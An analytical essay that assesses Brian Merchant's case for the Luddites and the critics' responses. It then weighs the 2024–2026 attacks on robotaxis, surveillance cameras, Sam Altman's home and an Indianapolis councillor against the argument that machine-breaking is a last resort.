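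Merchant says the Luddites did very well for about six months, winning higher wages and some bargaining power. Bellafiore doubts that people who "lost handily" are a model for anyone. Merchant replies that the state defeated them, not the superiority of the machines, and Bellafiore agrees on that point. Merchant also credits the Luddites with helping to create the movement that got the Combination Acts repealed in 1824. His clearest link between the Luddites and the repeal is Henson, but Henson worked for the repeal as a lobbyist, so his example supports petitioning at least as well as machine-breaking.

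The argument justifies breaking machines only while workers have no lawful alternative, and Merchant accepts this limit. In Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), he said, "Fortunately, we don't have to use hammers yet," and gave the reason that workers can now organise.

### Mellor and the killing of Horsfall

The murder of Horsfall is the hardest case for Merchant, because his hero, Mellor, planned it and none of the steps above would justify it. Horsfall was easy to hate because he had installed cannon to defend his machines and threatened to ride his horse through Luddite blood. But Merchant explains the killing mainly by what had happened to Mellor. Booth, whom Mellor had persuaded to join, died in the failed attack on Rawfolds mill. After that, Merchant told 99% Invisible, Mellor "kind of goes off the deep end" and became deeply unwell.

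Merchant does not excuse the murder. In that interview and in the one with Truthout, he said the Luddites assassinated Horsfall "in cold blood", which does not quite fit the picture of a man unhinged by grief. He told Truthout that they had crossed the line between violence to property and violence to people. He objects partly on practical grounds, because he thinks most working people could not accept the killing and the movement lost their support. He sympathizes with Mellor, but he also plainly thinks the killing was wrong.

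Merchant makes the line between damaging property and threatening people sound clearer than it was in 1812. Owners also feared for their lives, as Mueller notes in The New York Times, so Merchant cannot credit every concession to property damage alone.

### What Merchant proposes

Merchant proposes reforms. In his 2023 essay he writes that organising has been the best defence against automation. He wants governments to protect people in insecure work, enforce antitrust law and stop a handful of billionaires and investors from deciding how technology develops. He told 99% Invisible that the screenwriters' refusal to let studios generate scripts with AI was Luddism. He also noted that some Luddite proposals looked like what politicians now call a robot tax.

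None of this involves sabotage. In the 2023 interviews, Merchant came closest to supporting it when he defended activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, which stops the cars without damaging them. He told Scientific American that people were "completely justified" in doing this when the authorities had ignored public opposition. The activists had more in common with the knitters who removed the jack-wires from their frames than with the men who later smashed the frames.

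The excerpt from the end of the book is more ominous. Merchant writes that the time is "again ripe for targeting" harmful machinery, including gig platforms, warehouse surveillance, delivery robots and AI services. He recalls protesters throwing rocks at Google's commuter buses in San Francisco and French drivers rioting over Uber, and concludes that if workers are angry enough, "they might just reach, once again, for their hammers".

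Bellafiore took this as a call for a new uprising. Dave Karpf, who writes about the history of tech futurism, thought Merchant identified the Luddites with the claims they made on society rather than with machine-breaking. He noted that the modern Luddites in the book mostly use legitimate means. Karpf's reading fits the proposals better. The closing lines predict what may happen if nobody listens.

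Even so, they expose a gap in Merchant's position. He thinks gig workers' situation most resembles the Luddites', partly because laws such as California's Proposition 22 kept them from forming unions. Advice to organise is least useful to them, and the last-resort argument comes closest to applying to them. Merchant told Current Affairs that modern Luddites fight back with whatever tools they have and that "sometimes, that's a hammer," but he does not say what gig workers should do if reform never arrives.

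Merchant has not filled the gap since. In July 2026 he was still recommending more union members and contracts that make employers consult workers before bringing in AI, and he admitted that he had yet to write a political manifesto (Bateman and Merchant, 2026, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*). When the interviewer, Jon Bateman, asked how to weigh translators' jobs against travellers who want cheap translation, Merchant said he did not have the answer. Muldoon had raised much the same problem with Mueller's book.

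### Mueller's review

Mueller's review is friendly. He groups Merchant with Hobsbawm, Thompson and Kirkpatrick Sale, but calls him "something of an oddity" among them because Merchant is a technology columnist. He says the book's modern vocabulary makes the political stakes plainer. He observes that each generation of writers has used the Luddites for its own purposes, and he includes himself. He accepts that machine-breaking was a last resort, and adds that it became the Luddites' trademark because it worked.

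At the end, Mueller expresses his reservation that Merchant is keen to present the Luddites as "proto-unionist reformers rather than violent revolutionaries". He points out that Mellor's story closes with a letter from prison asking for his name to be added to a petition, and that the gig workers and advocates in the book "focus on regulation and fair treatment, never sabotage". Mueller grants that this is "not an unfair conclusion to draw", because no American workers' movement comes near the Luddites' militancy and President Biden was readier to listen than the Prince Regent had been. But he doubts that legislation will be enough, which is why he ends with his remark about "a few hammers".

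"Never sabotage" fairly describes the workers Merchant holds up as examples, though his last chapter does cover rocks and riots. He and Mueller agree about most of what the Luddites did but disagree about what machine-breaking was good for. Merchant treats it as a substitute for the bargaining that the law had banned, so in his view legal unions make it largely unnecessary. Mueller thinks it also taught workers to trust one another and to contest the machines themselves, and he doubts that unions reliably do either.

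Merchant and Mueller view the American car industry after the Second World War differently. In 2026 Merchant described those years as a time when workers shared in the gains from automation, with good pensions and wages that could buy a house. Mueller considers the same bargain a defeat because union leaders gave up control of the work.

Mueller's last line is more a suggestion than an argument, because he does not explain what the hammers would hit or how the damage would weaken Bezos or Musk. Chayka points out that no single machine runs artificial intelligence, and that a company could host its software elsewhere if someone attacked the servers. The Nottingham knitters did not face this problem with their hosiers' frames. Delivery robots and driverless cars, which Merchant mentions in his closing pages, are easier to reach.

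## What the writers said when machines were attacked, 2024 to 2026

Five months after *Blood in the Machine* came out, a crowd in San Francisco smashed and burned a driverless taxi. In June 2025 protesters burned several more in Los Angeles, and by early 2026 people in several states were destroying the cameras that police use to read licence plates. In April 2026 someone firebombed the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and someone else shot at the home of a councillor in Indianapolis. Merchant wrote or spoke about all of these attacks, mostly to explain them, and he sympathised with some of the people who broke machines.

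### The burned robotaxis

The San Francisco car belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google. It was holding up traffic in February 2024 when someone jumped on its bonnet. Others joined in, some people cheered, and others stood back in shock and filmed. Merchant quotes an eyewitness's account of this in an essay that Defector republished from his newsletter. He admits at the start that nobody yet knew exactly why the crowd attacked the car.

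Merchant offered an explanation anyway, arguing that people who think nobody is listening may turn on the technology itself. City officials and firefighters had opposed letting more robotaxis onto the streets, and activists had protested for months, but a state commission approved the expansion. Around the same time, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks. Soon afterwards, a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Merchant thought robotaxis were an obvious target because most of what Silicon Valley makes is software, which people can't physically attack.

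The essay is also sympathetic. Merchant rejected the idea that the crowd were hoodlums, arguing that nobody gathers to cheer the destruction of ordinary parked cars, and suggested that they were "legitimately angry". He predicted that the burned car "may merely be the first". His only advice was that Silicon Valley, and everyone else, should pay attention.

Merchant's point about parked cars is good evidence that the crowd cared about the car being a robotaxi. It is weaker evidence of a political motive, because a car with no driver is also easier to attack. Merchant began by saying that nobody knew the crowd's purpose, but he then gave it one by writing that hitting such machines is in many ways "a strike against Silicon Valley".

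The technology critic Douglas Rushkoff was less comfortable. Introducing an interview with Merchant in *What Would Luddites Say About Waymo Cars?* (2024), he saw something like "an expression of human agency" in the fire, but he could not condone violence "even against stuff", because he thinks attacks on infrastructure lead to attacks on people. That claim fits the Yorkshire croppers who went on to kill Horsfall much better than it fits the Nottinghamshire knitters.

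The Los Angeles fires happened during protests against immigration raids. Time reported that vandals had hit at least six Waymos. A company spokesman told Fortune (2025) that no riders or employees were hurt, and Waymo withdrew its cars from the city centre. The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis* concedes that nobody really knows why protesters chose Waymos. Some reportedly called them "spy cars", because the cars film their surroundings and the Los Angeles police had obtained and published some of the footage. The protesters may also have wanted to block a street without burning a car that somebody needed to get to work.

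Merchant saw the wrecked Waymos, and the labour journalist Sarah Jaffe quotes his report at length in *Capitalism Without Humans*. He mentioned the "spy cars" and technology companies' contracts with the immigration service, and complained that a Waymo adds to congestion, replaces a driver and sends any profits to Google's home town. He also observed that nobody is in the car to stop people from hailing it and destroying it.

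Jaffe approves of the fires more openly than Merchant does. She calls them "targeted defiance" and writes that the protesters knew exactly why Waymo exists and for whom. She considers organisation the better answer to being treated as disposable, and cites the Hollywood writers' strike. But she then offers raising hell as another answer, which comes close to a recommendation, though she does not tell readers to burn anything either.

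She also argues that the fires were direct action rather than symbolism, because a burned car doesn't run. But Waymo had about 300 cars in Los Angeles and kept operating elsewhere in the region, and the raids did not depend on robotaxis. If someone asks what good it does to burn a Waymo, Jaffe suggests replying that it is "too early to tell". The organisers she interviewed in Memphis could give a better answer about their own work, since they run a hotline for reporting immigration agents and a ride service for people afraid to travel alone.

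### Flock's cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes cameras that record the number plate, model and colour of every passing car, so police can look up where a driver has been. Police chiefs say the cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people. But Anderson (2026) reports in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* that officers have used the system to stalk former partners, and that a Texas sheriff's office used it to track a woman who may have had an abortion.

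In February 2026 Merchant reported in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine, that people had destroyed Flock cameras in at least five states. He wrote that someone had wrecked two cameras in La Mesa, near San Diego, a few weeks after the city kept its contract despite public protest. He thought someone might have staged the damage to leave a message. By August, Anderson had found reports of vandalism in at least 36 states. In Winona, Minnesota, thieves cut down all eight of the city's cameras, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

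The motive is clearer here than with the robotaxis because there is a public campaign against the cameras, though few vandals explain themselves. One opponent told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people were tired of hearing that they should "sit down and be quiet and write a letter". Others protest without breaking anything. Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, stands at a junction several times a week and blocks the camera's view with a sign on the end of a roof rake.

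Merchant's February report mainly describes and explains the damage, though he signs off a note to subscribers in it with "hammers up". He was blunter that summer in an interview with the organiser Kelly Hayes (*The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*). He called Flock's cameras a "truly horrible" technology and said that people were "on the side of the saboteurs" because most could see that the cameras were tools of a surveillance state. He presented this as a description of public opinion, which he plainly shares.

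Merchant (2026) later offered some evidence for it in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, pointing out that a grand jury had refused to indict a man filmed destroying Flock equipment. The refusal is striking, but it is one case. Many people who want their council to remove a camera would still object to a neighbour sawing it down.

Merchant's recommendations are much milder than his sympathies. When Hayes asked what winning would mean, he said that people should keep opposing the companies in city halls, outside data centres and in the streets. He also wanted technology to be developed democratically and some way to ensure that everyone benefits from it. In July he told Bateman that how well new machinery turns out depends on how much democratic say workers have over it. He saw union contracts as a first step, though management had broken the one he cited and the dispute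 had gone to the federal labour board.

He does like to see devices smashed on stage. At the "Luddite tribunals" he helped start, a panel debates whether a device does society more harm than good, and somebody smashes it with a hammer if the vote goes against it. Audience members bring their own devices, so nobody loses property against their will.

### The attacks on people

In early April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had just voted to approve a data centre. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". On 10 April, according to police, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then went to OpenAI's offices, where he threatened to burn the building and kill everyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. Less than two days later,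 police arrested two people on suspicion of firing a gun at the same house from a car. OpenAI says the shooting had nothing to do with Altman.

Merchant described these events at the start of *Why the AI backlash has turned violent*, an article he published that month. A reader's blog post with the same title summarises his explanation in four points: AI companies advertise mass layoffs, they lobby against any limits on what they do, some of their leaders say the technology could end humanity, and people feel that the industry is forcing data centres on them.

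Only the point about extinction matches what the Texan had written, since his essays and posts were about AI wiping out humanity rather than wages or job losses. Dee (2026), in *Fighting technology is futile*, adds that he was active on the public server of PauseAI, a network that wants a moratorium on the most advanced systems. When he posted that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him, and PauseAI later banned him. His public defender has suggested that he was having an acute mental health crisis. Altman could not have settled the Texan's grievance by treating his own workers better, the way a mill owner could have settled the Luddites' grievances.

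Merchant (2026) wrote in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* that AI will not go rogue and kill everyone, although he reported that safety researchers still working at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed. He thinks the danger comes from the companies and the people who run them. Yet he also suggested that the idea of extinction "may help fuel the movement" against big tech. That is awkward to welcome five months after the firebombing, because a belief that everyone is about to die can make almost any act seem proportionate.

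The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* compares the attack on Altman with the murder of Horsfall, which Merchant condemns. By his standard, the attacks on Altman's and Gibson's homes were also wrong, whatever their causes. In August he referred to the spring's "anti-AI and anti-data center actions", with a link to his article on the violence. Given his standard, that wording was unhelpful, because activists use the word "actions" for marches.

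Other people have further blurred the distinction between attacking machines and threatening people. The description of 404 Media's podcast interview with Merchant, *The New Luddites* (2026), counts burned Waymos and broken cameras as "political violence", along with threats to politicians. According to The Week's *AI*, many people on social media justified the attacks on Altman. Employees are at risk as well as executives. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

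### Is it collective bargaining by riot?

In Hobsbawm's account, machine-breakers could bargain because they faced someone who could grant their demand, and they could stop once he did. The crowd in San Francisco did not work for Waymo and asked it for nothing, so there was nothing to bargain over. The protesters in Los Angeles demanded an end to the immigration raids, which Waymo could not grant.

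Jaffe has a partial answer, taken from the writer Joshua Clover. Factory workers could strike because they were able to stop production, but people who have no steady job, or who are managed by an app, can only interrupt traffic and trade. This plausibly explains why people riot, but it leaves out bargaining, since a riot can end without any agreement.

The attacks on Flock's cameras fit Hobsbawm's model better. A city council can cancel its contract, and it knows that the campaigners want it to. The attackers break the same cameras that the campaigners want removed, so nobody would have a reason to continue once the city had taken them down. At least some neighbours approve. Anderson cites a count by the campaign group DeFlock, according to which at least 100 cities have switched off such cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. In August Flock also shortened its recommended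 data storage period.

It is hard to say how much of this the vandals achieved, because the company and the councils also faced crowded meetings, news reports of police misuse and a legal campaign that signed up more than 25,000 people for a week of events in August. Hobsbawm had the same difficulty judging what the revolt of 1830 achieved.

The shooting in Indianapolis meets more of Hobsbawm's conditions than the burned taxis do, because the gunman left a clear demand and Gibson was one of the people who could vote on it. Hobsbawm was explaining when an attack can work as pressure, not whether it is right. Anyone who defends machine-breaking only because it was rational has no grounds for objecting to what the gunman did.

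### Had lawful means failed?

In his Waymo essay, Merchant presents machine-breaking as a last resort. He wrote that the Luddites took up hammers because "democracy was off the table", and that people today have little meaningful recourse against big tech. San Francisco is an example, because the state overruled the city. La Mesa, where the council kept its cameras, is another. The council in nearby San Diego also kept its cameras, after a meeting at which most of the public wanted them removed.

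But these people still had lawful ways to contest the decisions they lost. Residents of La Mesa can vote against their councillors, and Californians can vote against their governor. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) notes that the Luddites had neither unions nor a democratic system. Gig drivers have the strongest case for saying they are out of lawful options, because they often cannot unionise, but Rushkoff described the people who attacked the San Francisco car as skateboarders and other locals.

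Lawful opposition has also been working. Merchant told Hayes that the opponents of data centres "are winning", and recalled that at one point about 30 per cent of the projects that met sustained opposition had been cancelled. He had watched residents of Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, stop a data centre at city hall and then get the city to ban data centres altogether. Jaffe reports that farmers in St. Charles, Missouri, helped to win a year-long ban on construction. Together with the 100 cities that have dropped their cameras, these victories are strong evidence against the last-resort argument. Much of that evidence comes from two of the writers most sympathetic to the argument.

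Merchant could reply that city officials often give way only when public anger frightens them. That may be true, but it makes sabotage one form of pressure among several rather than a last resort. Merchant told Rushkoff that machine-breaking "always hung around in the background" long before the Luddites.

### The critics

Like Bellafiore, Dee objects that the Luddites lost. She accepts Merchant's view that they opposed exploitation rather than technology, and thinks a better-organised movement aimed at owners rather than machines might have achieved more. She expects the new violence to fail because most of the people turning to petrol bombs are not asking economic questions. Her explanation is persuasive about the Texan but less fair to the opponents of Flock, who object to a particular use of a particular machine.

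She also writes that nobody can change where the species is going, "only how fast it gets there". She means this as a warning against futile resistance, but it implies that people can slow things down, which is the aim of Mueller's "decelerationist" politics. Although they did not stop AI, the towns that banned data centres kept them from being built there.

Rinehart (2026), in *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, denies in his title that this is "the Luddites' era". Merchant himself has made the best argument for that view, which is that workers can now organise legally. Rinehart lists the vandalised taxis with the firebombing and the Indianapolis shots, and warns of people who "terrorize" those who embrace the future. The shots were meant to frighten, as he says, but nobody was inside the burned Waymo taxis, and a reader who groups all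 these events together will misjudge both the danger and the remedy.

National Review's *The Rising Tide of Anti-AI Violence* approvingly quotes the phrase "deranged Luddites" from *The Washington Post*'s editorial board. Hobsbawm spent much of his 1952 article arguing against that view of the Luddites. Still, the writers who made them admirable again cannot complain much when critics bring up Horsfall.

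Researchers who study extremism are more careful. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* quotes Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada, who told *The Guardian* that ideologues aren't needed to radicalise people against AI when technology executives make such a good case themselves. His remark agrees with Merchant's explanation and does not excuse anyone. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends condemning the violence while taking the grievances seriously, and warns against treating ordinary critics of technology as extremists.

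Merchant told Hayes that American authorities were already watching opponents of data centres and using terms such as "domestic extremists" for them. He thought that only the movement's support among both conservatives and progressives had prevented a wider crackdown. If he is right, peaceful campaigners have the most to lose when writers on either side fail to distinguish between holding a public meeting, breaking a camera and firing a shot through someone's door.
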